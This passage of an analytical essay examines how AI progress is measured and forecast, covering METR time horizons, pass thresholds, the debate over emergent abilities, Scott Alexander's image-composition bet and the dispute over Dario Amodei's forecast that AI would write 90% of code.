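Cotra's forecasts of the 50% horizon have the same problem. In January 2026 Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40. In March, after Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours in February, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is far closer to the January forecast. But the March guess was about the sorts of tasks in the old set, and nobody can measure a 100-hour horizon on those tasks.

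The 27-hour figure also applies only to tasks with checkable answers. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Fifty steps without a mistake

Some tasks have a strict mark built in, because one mistake ruins the result. The chances multiply, as they do for a milestone that requires every task. With n steps, each with the same independent chance a of going right, the chance of finishing is a^n. For 50 steps:

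| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

If a model's accuracy on individual steps rises gradually from 90% to 99%, someone who scores finished tasks sees it go from almost never succeeding to succeeding more than half the time.

This simple model also predicts the gap between the 50% and 80% marks. An AI can finish a 50-step task half the time with an error rate of 1.4% per step, but finishing it 80% of the time requires an error rate of 0.45%, about a third as high. The same ratio holds for any number of steps, so an AI with a constant error rate would have an 80% horizon about a third as long as its 50% horizon.

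METR's gaps are much wider than that. Some of the difference is noise, since METR's estimates of task length can easily be wrong by a factor of three, and such errors widen the gap between the two horizons. But GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks and never solved another third, which suggests that tasks of the same length also differ a great deal in how hard they are for AI. Models can also notice and fix their own mistakes, which the a^n formula rules out.

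### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On multi-digit arithmetic, for example, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size and then improved steeply. Nobody could have predicted the improvement from the smaller models' scores, which worried people who wanted warning of dangerous abilities.

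Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. They use the arithmetic above to explain how a model's accuracy on each token (a word, part of a word or a few digits) can improve smoothly with size while its chance of getting a whole string of tokens right stays near zero and then rises sharply.

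"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3 models' sums by how many tokens separated each answer from the correct one, and the sharp jump became a gradual improvement. It also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exactly matching answer, and the other only when the model's top choice among several options is correct. Grading one family of models with the Brier score instead of the multiple-choice metric made the jumps disappear. The paper also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported it, by scoring them all-or-nothing.

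Small tests make the effect worse. A model that completes 0.5% of 50-step tasks has about a 60% chance of failing every item on a 100-item test, which would give it the same score as a model with no ability.

Wei answered that people often want exact correctness, and a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. That's true, but it doesn't mean the improvement was unpredictable. If per-step accuracy is rising steadily, a forecaster with those figures can estimate when the whole task will become feasible.

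Some jumps still appear under a finer metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. On several benchmarks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, then began to climb. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, this pattern remained when they used continuous metrics. Catherine Olsson and colleagues found a different kind of jump in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Early in training, language models quite suddenly form components that copy patterns from earlier in the text, and the change shows up as a bump in the loss itself, which has no pass mark.

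Schaeffer and colleagues did not deny that such cases could exist. They claimed that the metric explained most of the examples people had reported, and this has held up well for tasks like arithmetic. But the same explanation can't be assumed for a new ability that nobody has measured finely.

Asking whether progress is "really" smooth also assumes a scale with equal units, and Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units in the way that degrees Celsius do. Neither per-step accuracy nor whole-task success is the true scale. Per-step accuracy gives forecasters earlier warning, but forecasts are usually about whole-task success.

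### Acceptable quality in the MIT FutureTech study

A pass mark can also be a standard of quality. Mertens and colleagues, at the research group MIT FutureTech, released their first results in March 2026, based on more than 17,000 ratings across more than 3,000 labour-market tasks. (The larger figures given earlier come from a later version of the study.) They kept only tasks where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote a realistic example of each task in about 150 words. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated answers from five models without being told that AI had written them.

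The scale ran from 1 to 9. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits as minimally sufficient, an 8 that it was of average quality, and a 9 that it was superior. The study's fitted curves, which pool all 41 models, give these results:

| Lowest acceptable rating | Success on a 2.5-hour task | Length of task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (minimally sufficient) | 60% | About 55 hours |
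| 8 (average) | 49% | About 2 hours |
| 9 (superior) | 26% | None |

Raising the standard from "sufficient" to "average" lowers the success rate by only 11 points but cuts the time horizon by a factor of 28. The curves are so flat that a small vertical shift moves the crossing point a long way. Mertens and colleagues prefer to report changes in success rates because a slight improvement on a nearly flat curve can look like an extremely fast doubling time.

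The choice of success rate matters even more here than in METR's data. By the third quarter of 2025, the leading models could do week-long tasks at a 50% success rate, one-hour tasks at 70%, and tasks of no more than about five minutes at 80%. On tasks of three to four hours, success rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% five quarters later. If the odds of success keep growing at that rate, success on these tasks will reach 80% in early 2027, nearly three years after it reached 50%. That is about four times the nine months calculated for GPT-5, even though the study's doubling time of 3.8 months is almost the same as METR's.

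The study's title, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, refers to this difference in steepness. In a wave, the curve is steep and AI goes quickly from failing to succeeding at tasks of a certain length, while in a tide, the curve is flat and AI gets gradually better at everything. Mertens and colleagues found a tide, with a slope less than a third as steep as the one they calculated from METR's original data.

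The slope of success against task length varies across the study's 22 job families. In personal care and service, a tenfold increase in task length lowers success from 60% to about 37%. Five other families, including management and computing, have smaller but statistically significant slopes. In the rest, the slope is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but some of those families had a few hundred ratings or fewer, so a real slope could easily have gone undetected.

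Narrower groups of tasks might show more sudden jumps, or "waves". Suppose there are ten kinds of task, and each year AI goes from never succeeding at one of them to always succeeding. The average success rate rises by ten points a year, but the workers who do each kind of task experience a sudden jump. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that pooling could flatten their curves. They found no sign that individual models had steeper curves, but that check doesn't separate the kinds of task within a family. "Rising tide" therefore reasonably describes the labour market as a whole, but it is weak evidence that any particular worker will see gradual change.

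The format may also flatten the curve by making long tasks look easier than they are. Models could write at most 700 words, even for a task rated at a week of work, such as designing a nine-month training programme for future managers. A rater might accept a good 700-word outline that an employer would regard as the first day's work.

### Strict and lenient marks

The case for a strict pass mark is that unreliable work may be worth very little. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six recent models on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The same work looks much better when measured by average grades, which were 65% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 82% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Two Claude models also reached the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

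Real work tends to be messier than test items. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap must come from differences in the tasks and in how the companies scored them, but it is too large to treat a benchmark horizon as a description of office work.

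A lenient mark can be measured more precisely, because a test with a few hundred tasks can locate the 50% point far better than the 99% point. It also gives earlier notice. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, so a forecaster can use the 50% trend to estimate when AI will reach 80%.

The right pass mark for practical purposes depends on the consequences of failure. A comment under Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* points out that a 50% success rate is transformative for a researcher who checks every result, but disastrous for a company that sends the output straight to customers. Suppose a task takes a person two hours and checking an AI's attempt takes 20 minutes. Trying the AI first saves time on average if it succeeds more than one time in six, because 20 minutes is a sixth of two hours. If a computer can check the attempts at almost no expense, as with some mathematical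 proofs, even a 1% success rate can be useful.

Without a check, the threshold is much higher. If a failure does 20 times as much harm as a success does good, the AI has to succeed more than 20 times in 21, or about 95% of the time, to do more good than harm. On GPT-5's curve, AI passes that mark between 19 and 34 months after it passes 50%.

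## When a few test items stand for a general ability

A test with a sensible pass mark can still contain the wrong questions. Nobody can test an AI system on every picture a person might describe, so people who bet on a broad ability usually agree on a proxy test, a small set of items that stands for the rest. The blogger Scott Alexander and a reader called Vitor did this in June 2022. Alexander won three years later, and people immediately disagreed about what his win showed.

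### Five prompts and $100

OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, an image generator that could draw the parts of a scene but often combined them wrongly. When Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right, it drew the shapes and colours but not in the arrangement he described. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to combine parts as a description specifies.

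Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most of this. Vitor thought the mistakes showed that the systems had no internal model of the world, and wrote that "truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI. Vitor offered to bet and invited suggestions for the terms. Alexander proposed five prompts, which he reprinted in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025). In paraphrase:

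- stained glass: a woman in a library, a raven on her shoulder, and a key in the raven's mouth
- oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art: a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
- 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

On 1 June 2025, the best available image generator would get ten tries at each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. If he and his opponent disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge.

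A model could win the bet with three correct images out of 50. If it draws a prompt correctly with probability p on each of ten independent tries, its chance of passing that prompt is 1 − (1 − p)^10. When p is 10% for all five prompts, the model has a 77% chance of winning, and when p is 20%, it has a 99% chance. The bet therefore required much less than reliable composition, and Vitor predicted that meeting even these terms would take more than three years.

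### Three years of verdicts

| Model, date and judge | Raven | Cat | Llama | Fox | Farmer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, June 2022, Alexander | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Imagen, September 2022, Alexander | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Imagen, September 2022, Surge AI | No | Yes | Split | No | No | 1 |
| Midjourney, January 2024, Surge AI | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
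| DALL-E 3, January 2024, Surge AI | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| Imagen 3, December 2024, Alexander | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| GPT-4o, June 2025, Alexander and Gwern | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |

Alexander first claimed to have won the bet in September 2022, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen would not generate people, so he replaced them with robots in the prompts. He counted the last robot as a farmer because it had a hat, and argued that asking for a robot had made the prompt harder. PARTI, another Google model, passed two prompts and got a third right on its eleventh image, one over the limit.

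Many readers thought the grading was generous. Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labelling company Surge AI, had ten of its raters look at the same Imagen pictures. Surge AI reported that only the cat clearly passed, with nine of the ten accepting the best image. The raters split five to five on the llama because the bell looked more like a globe. Nobody saw a farmer or a cathedral, and most of the basketballs looked orange. When raters guessed the prompts from the pictures, they took the raven's key for a cane or an umbrella in the robot's hand. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

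Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would succeed in 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The 85 forecasters put the chance at 90%. Alexander cites a figure of 62% from prediction markets.

In January 2024 Surge AI tested two newer models. Midjourney failed on all 50 images. It left out the bells, keys and lipstick, and sometimes merged the man with the cat or the astronaut with the fox. DALL-E 3 got nine of ten cat pictures right but only two of ten farmer pictures, usually because the ball was orange. The llama never had a bell on its tail and the raven never had a key in its mouth. Three correct images could have won the bet if each came from a different prompt, but DALL-E 3's 11 correct images covered only two prompts.

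The pictures for the fox prompt came very close to matching it. In one, the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut. In another, the astronaut held the fox, but people who described the picture without knowing the prompt saw a cherry or a tongue where the lipstick should have been. Metaculus resolved its question as "No", which gives a 90% forecast a Brier score of 0.81. If one picture had shown the astronaut holding a fox that was clearly wearing lipstick, the same forecast would have scored 0.01.

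Late in 2024, people tried the prompts on Google's Imagen 3. Alexander counted three passes in one set of results, which would have been enough to win. Another user counted four, including the fox. Alexander couldn't reach Chen for a ruling, so he let the bet run. On 1 June 2025, a reader generated the images with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and all five were right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

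### Marcus's objection

Alexander's post opened by describing the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality". In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered composition. He called Alexander's description a motte and bailey, in which someone defends a modest claim and then acts as if they had established a much bolder one.

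To show the difference, Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the man had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. Marcus also argued that the bet's prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them, and that a handful of outputs is weak evidence of how a system works.

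Alexander and Marcus had already had a similar dispute in 2022. In *My Bet*, Alexander took nine prompts that Marcus had used to show GPT-2's failings and ran them on a recent version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. It also scored 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. Each time, Alexander tried a similar new example to check that OpenAI hadn't patched the published one by hand. He admitted that the results didn't prove Marcus wrong, since someone could fix every complaint about the 1960s chatbot ELIZA and still not have an intelligent machine. In *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, Alexander quotes Marcus's reply that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had gone up but the underlying problem remained.

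By 2025 Alexander held that "real understanding" is pattern-matching at a greater depth, so a model that handles deeper patterns is making progress towards it. He also gave a counterexample to the claim in his own headline. GPT-4o couldn't quite draw a lipsticked fox with a red basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. Alexander compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expected models to improve when they could plan a picture in stages and check it against the prompt.

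In the comments under the post, Marcus complained that Alexander had presented a win over an unknown opponent as an answer to Marcus. Another reader pointed out that the post was about a bet with Vitor. Others worried that the models might have been trained on the prompts. Alexander replied that the models did about as well on new prompts of similar difficulty. When a reader suggested a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit in eyeshadow, he posted a successful picture of one.

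The rabbit is small but direct evidence on the disagreement. If GPT-4o had only learned the five famous prompts, it should have failed on fresh ones that were equally hard. Marcus's stage scene was fresh but also much harder, so GPT-4o could have failed it for either reason. A model that gets each detail right 90% of the time, independently, will get a picture with three details right 73% of the time and one with ten details right 35% of the time. Marcus himself reports that GPT-4o got one short scene right, in which a scientist at a nightclub balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee. GPT-4o most likely had a general ability to compose short scenes but became less reliable as scenes got more complicated. This supports Marcus's view that it hadn't mastered composition and Alexander's view that it hadn't just memorised the prompts.

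### Image models on harder tests

Newer models show the same pattern, with higher scores. GenEval, a 2023 test, checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, which is close to what the bet's prompts required. The best scores have risen from 0.61 to about 0.90. Some of the remaining errors come from GenEval's automatic grader, which *EPIC* (2026) found rejecting pictures that GPT-5.5 judged correct.

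Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, looked for prompts that the best models still fail, and wrote 801 of them with help from AI. One asks for a picture of 23 dice that add up to 131, and another for a compass on a boat, with its needle pointing at the setting sun. A picture gets strict credit only if it meets every requirement.

| System | Strict score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1, the image generator in GPT-4o | 5.2 |
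| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro, the best image model tested | 23.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, after GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the prompt | 33.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing a program that draws the picture | 40.5 |

The generator that passed all five of Alexander's prompts on the first try scores 5.2 here. Neither result is a fair summary of its ability to compose pictures. Hu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult prompts and say that the scores don't represent performance on easy ones. Many of the prompts also test arithmetic, chemistry notation or knowledge of the world. But a compass needle that points the wrong way is a failure of composition that anyone can see. If "AI has mastered image composition" means that a model can draw whatever a person can clearly describe, the claim is still false in late 2026.

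The last two rows offer some support for Alexander's guess about planning. When a language model first rewrites the prompt to work out the details, the image model's score more than doubles. But the gains are mostly in calculation and written text. On spatial and three-dimensional reasoning, which is closer to what the bet was about, rewriting the prompt lowered the strict score from 18.4 to 12.5.

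### Construct validity

Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate it with the question of whether Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. A tester has to choose some vases and decide what counts as a correct answer. If all the vases are from the Yuan dynasty, Kevin's success is evidence of his ability with Ming vases only to the extent that Yuan and Ming vases are alike.

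They list several signs of a valid test, and the five prompts show some of them. A test has face validity if it looks like a good match for the ability. The prompts have face validity because each contains a detail that a model could easily attach to the wrong thing, for example by putting lipstick on the astronaut. A test has convergent validity if other tests of the same ability give the same result. The evidence for this is mixed, since GPT-4o also passed readers' new prompts of similar length but failed Marcus's prompts and nearly all of GenOlympiad.

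The prompts are weaker on divergent validity, which requires that a test not also measure something else. Alexander failed Imagen 3's raven picture partly because it wasn't stained glass, which is a matter of style. Another prompt, "A man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat", is ambiguous about who is wearing the hat, although most of Surge AI's raters thought it was the cat. The bet had only one item of each kind, and *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns that one failed item may reflect ambiguous wording or an unlucky output. The paper defines a capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar items.

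Finally, a test has ecological validity if it resembles the conditions in which people will use the system. Someone who wants a funny picture for a blog post would learn a lot from the five prompts, but an illustrator whose client sends a page of requirements would learn less.

A perfect score on five items is also consistent with a wide range of success rates. A model that draws such prompts correctly 55% of the time has a 5% chance of getting all five right on the first try (0.55^5), so the GPT-4o result is good evidence for a rate above 55% but weak evidence for one above 90%. Even this assumes the five prompts were a random sample of the scenes people care about, but Alexander made them up.

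### Items picked because a model failed them

Alexander sensibly chose prompts that DALL-E 2 had failed, since nobody would bet on prompts a model could already draw, but choosing items this way exaggerates later progress. Suppose two models each draw 60% of all prompts correctly, and their failures are unrelated. On a list of prompts that the first model failed, the second will score 60%. Someone who saw only that list would think AI had improved from 0% to 60%, although the two models are equally good.

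The same effect can make a current model look worse than it is. Marcus's counterexamples and the GenOlympiad prompts are hard for today's models because people picked them for being hard. When critics collect failures from each new model and optimists retest them on the next one, the critics will always find incompetence and the optimists rapid improvement, and both results will be real. To learn how much the general ability has changed, someone would have to give old and new models the same prompts, chosen without regard to which model fails them.

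Developers may also train on known test items, or on thousands of similar ones, until the test measures preparation more than the wider ability. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) added a newer set of prompts, GenEval2, because researchers had reused the original GenEval so heavily that models might have adapted to it. UniEvo-VL's training prompts don't overlap with GenEval's 553 test prompts, but this rules out only exact copies, not similar prompts. In Alexander's case, the rabbit and similar pictures make special preparation unlikely, though nobody outside OpenAI can check.

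### Having a capability

Harding and Sharadin also propose that a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". The condition about trying separates inability from other reasons for failure. In 2022, for example, Imagen failed to draw a woman in a library because Google had blocked pictures of people. Harding and Sharadin treat such filters as background conditions, not as part of the model, so this failure doesn't show that Imagen lacked the ability.

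Harding and Sharadin's definition also requires a model to succeed reliably. Under the bet's rule, DALL-E 3 passed the farmer prompt with two correct images out of ten, which few people would call reliable. A model could have met the bet's terms on all five prompts without having the capability, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, for any of them. GPT-4o's five first-try successes are much better evidence, but only of a narrow ability. Harding and Sharadin note that a test that covers only part of an ability supports only a claim about a more specific one.

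One objection is that "tried" is too vague a word for a system that may not have intentions. GPT-Image-2.5 scores 14.9 on GenOlympiad with the original prompts and 33.0 with rewritten ones. Perhaps the rewriting got the model to try properly, in which case it already had the higher ability. Or perhaps GPT-5.6 Sol did the difficult part when it rewrote the prompts, by working out which numbers the dice should show. If any helpful prompt counts as making a model try, it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability.

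Harding and Sharadin put the word in quotation marks and spend most of their paper defining it for AI models, so they are aware that its everyday meaning is inadequate. A tester can also reduce the problem by forbidding prompts that contain part of the solution. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines capability without referring to trying. It counts a capability as present if a model's average performance, over a range of questions and prompts, stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes in wording. But someone still has to choose the range. With either definition, we can determine whether GPT-4o can compose short scenes or scenes with twenty requirements, but not which of these abilities Vitor and Alexander were arguing about in 2022.

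### Going back to the broad claim

Vitor and Alexander agreed to settle their bet about composition with five prompts. Vitor had asked for a way to make the disagreement testable and accepted this one, so Vitor couldn't refuse to pay on the grounds that AI hadn't "truly solved" composition. If that were allowed, only Alexander could have lost. By the same terms, Alexander should get credit only for correctly forecasting that a model would pass three of the five prompts by June 2025.

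Vitor can still believe the broad claim, but with less confidence. Suppose someone in 2022 thought composition was equally likely to need a breakthrough or only ordinary progress. Suppose they also gave a model a 20% chance of passing by 2025 if a breakthrough was needed, and a 90% chance if it wasn't. Once a model passed, their probability that a breakthrough was needed should have fallen from 50% to 18%. If every model had failed, it should have risen to 89%. A pass is therefore evidence against the broad claim for anyone who would have treated failure as strong support for it.

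Vitor responded similarly in the comments, admitting to having been too pessimistic, "but not by a lot". Vitor said that the prompts had been a bit too easy, that a two-year bet would have gone the other way, and that AI was still far from truly solving the problem. Vitor also denied ever agreeing to the robots. The complaint about easy prompts would have been more convincing if Vitor had made it in 2022. Surge AI had questioned how well the bet measured image understanding in January 2024, when DALL-E 3 had just failed it and nobody could use the question to escape a loss.

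Marcus, by contrast, never accepted the prompts as a fair test. He says he stayed out of the bet because he thought it was stupid. He offered Alexander a new bet that clear failures of composition will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. This is closer to the broad claim, but they would have to agree on how long someone may search, how complicated a prompt may be, and who decides whether an image counts as a failure.

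## Whose work is counted, and in what units

People disagree about whether some forecasts came true even though those forecasts gave a number and a deadline. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made one on 10 March 2025. Describing a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", he said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (transcript of *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2025). He added that in twelve months, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code."

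The 90% forecast had a deadline of 10 September 2025 at the latest. The twelve-month forecast contains the word "may", so hardly any outcome could prove it wrong. If Amodei meant a 30% chance and it didn't happen, his Brier score would be 0.09, which is good. In both forecasts he left open whose code he meant and how to count it.

### Verdicts by population and unit

In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (Redwood Research, October 2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt checked the 90% forecast. He charitably assumed it was only about Anthropic. He mainly counted *merged* lines, meaning lines that engineers add to a codebase that colleagues use or that the company might release.

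Greenblatt estimated from private conversations with Anthropic staff and Amodei's public remarks that AI wrote something like 50% of the company's merged lines of code. A minority of teams had reached about 90%. If single-use scripts also count, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, though he warned that this was hard to measure.

The table combines his estimates with the closest figures for the rest of the industry. Each verdict applies to the forecast "90% by September 2025". Engineering output means the finished work a team delivers, however many lines of code it takes.

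| Whose work | Merged lines | All useful code, including throwaway scripts | Engineering output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best teams at Anthropic | Roughly right: about 90% in October 2025 | No data | No data |
| All of Anthropic | Wrong: nearer 50% in October 2025 | Possibly right: nearer 90% than 50% in October 2025 | No data for 2025 |
| All professional software work | Wrong: 20–25% in September 2025 | Wrong: about 40% in September 2025 | No data |

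The industry figures are the weakest, because they come from a chatbot. Reporters at The Information asked Anthropic's own model, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. One start-up founder told the reporters that the 90% figure might be true of frontend code, the part of a website or app that users interact with, but the share was much lower for the code behind it.

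Better evidence also puts the industry far below 90%. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, cites a study published in *Science* in January 2026, which found that AI had written about 29% of US Python functions on GitHub. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a similar figure in April 2025, but he was describing Microsoft's own repositories. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* quotes him as saying "maybe 20%, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos today".

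A repository holds years of old code, so AI's share of it rises slowly. Suppose a company has 100 million lines written by people and then adds 10 million, 90% of them written by AI. AI's share of the repository is then only about 8%. Amodei's forecast was about the code that AI "is writing", so Nadella's figure, taken literally, doesn't test it.

### Being late and changing the description

Anthropic's staff have given many company-wide figures. Greenblatt quotes Amodei's two statements from 2025, and Nolan reports the two from January 2026. The figure for May 2026 is from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the last is from the company's stock-market filing, which Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) describes.

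| Date | Who gave the figure | AI's share of code at Anthropic | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" | Not stated |
| October 2025 | Amodei | 90%, then only "on many teams" | Not stated |
| October 2025 | Greenblatt | About 50% | Merged lines |
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code | "pretty much 100%" | Not stated |
| January 2026 | An Anthropic spokesperson | 70–90% | Not stated |
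| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Merged lines |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Over 90% | Code contributions |

Anyone following only the highest figures would have seen the share rise from 90% to 100%, fall to 80% and return to 90%. Claude almost certainly didn't write less code in the spring. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only merged lines. It also calls the 80% figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work.

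If the description stays fixed at merged lines across all of Anthropic, the forecast came true late. Assuming that "contributions" means roughly the same as merged lines, the company's published share had passed 90% by September 2026, 18 months after the interview and a year after the deadline. The true date could be somewhat earlier, because the records have gaps. Greenblatt guessed in October 2025 that it would take 9 to 15 months in all, so he was probably a little optimistic too.

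He also estimated how large the penalty for the miss should be. "Three to six months" suggests a median of about four and a half months, which he took to imply a 65% chance of success within six months. At 65%, the Brier score is 0.42 if the judge counts merged lines at Anthropic and 0.12 if the judge accepts throwaway scripts and finds that the share had reached 90%.

Amodei's later remarks contain a different error, because they narrow whose work "the code" refers to. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether the model was writing 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied "on many teams", "not uniformly".

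A few teams can reach 90% long before the company does. If two of ten equally productive teams are at 90% and the other eight are at 40%, the company average is 50%. Choosing the successful teams after the deadline turns a forecast about the whole company into one that any team can fulfil.

Critics can change the description as well. Amodei complained in September 2025 that people thought the forecast had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". He had a point, because he had said in the original interview that programmers would still have to decide what to build and how to design it, and that their productivity would probably rise. ITPro described the forecast as covering code "previously churned out by software developers", which would exclude programs nobody would have written without AI. Amodei had made no such exclusion.

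A reader who knows that a forecast came true a year late can expect the same forecaster's next date to slip too. If the forecaster instead changes the description to fit what happened, the reader has nothing to correct for.

### "The code" at Anthropic or everywhere

The wording and setting of the forecast support reading it as being about all code. Amodei said "the code" without limiting it to one company. He was answering a question about AI's effect on employment, and a few sentences later he said that AI would eventually do everything people can do "in every industry". He was speaking at a foreign-policy institution, where most listeners probably had little reason to care who writes the code at Anthropic. The Information's reporters and ITPro both understood him to mean all code.

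Reading the forecast as a claim about Anthropic is mostly a matter of charity. Amodei introduced it with "what we are finding", which sounds like first-hand experience, and he could see his own company's figures but not everyone else's. It is also hard to believe he expected banks and government departments to hand over 90% of their programming to AI within six months, but he might not have thought about them. When he defended the forecast in October, he included other companies, so even he didn't treat it as a claim about Anthropic alone.

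"All code" is the fairer reading of what he said. Greenblatt also thought this reading would be reasonable, and noted that it makes the forecast look substantially worse. Merged lines didn't reach 90% by the deadline on either reading, but the choice of reading affects how late the forecast was. Anthropic reached 90% within about 18 months, and there is no good figure for the industry in late 2026.

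The industry's share has probably risen a lot since the 29% estimate. In a separate analysis of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic reports that the proportion of GitHub projects with coding agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. That measure counts a project if an agent did anything in it, however little.

Another clue is the number of commits, or saved batches of changes. *When AI builds itself* reports that GitHub had about one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, or about 14 billion a year. If people still made one billion a year and AI made the rest, AI's share would be 93%. But people may well be making more commits than before, and GitHub also hosts hobby projects and automated accounts.

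A year after the forecast, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) similarly suggested, without data, that AI might by then be writing 90% or more of all new lines. Most of these would be in programs that would otherwise not exist, while people wrote about as many lines as before. If that is right, the forecast came true on its broadest reading soon after the deadline, but largely because AI was writing additional programs rather than taking over programmers' existing work.

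### Lines and productivity

AI's share of lines of code reaches 90% when it writes nine lines for every line people write. This can happen because people write less than they used to or because AI adds much more. When code takes little effort to produce, people ask for charts, tests and one-off tools that they would never have spent an afternoon writing, which makes 90% easy to reach.

Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines a month by hand, all of them needed. The table shows three ways for AI to reach a 90% share, assuming that checking AI's code takes no time and that each extra line in the last row is worth a hundredth of an ordinary one.

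| What changes | Human lines | AI lines | AI's share | Output per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over 900 lines, and all lines were equally hard | 100 | 900 | 90% | 10 times as high |
| AI takes over the easiest 900 lines, which took half the team's time | 100 | 900 | 90% | 2 times as high |
| People write as much as before, and AI adds extras | 1,000 | 9,000 | 90% | 1.09 times as high |

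In practice, checking takes time, which lowers all three figures. Greenblatt guessed that 90% at Anthropic would make engineers less than twice as productive, partly because AI lets people generate a lot of low-value code. A reader expected a gain of at least four times, and objected that so small a gain would require the quality of merged code to have dropped a long way. But the gain can be small without any drop in quality. In the second row, every line is as good as before, and the gain is only twofold because the hardest lines still take people as long as before.

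Amodei doesn't equate lines of code with work. In Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude*, he says that when Claude writes 90% of the code, "you need just as many software engineers", who can edit, write the hardest 10% or supervise AI models.

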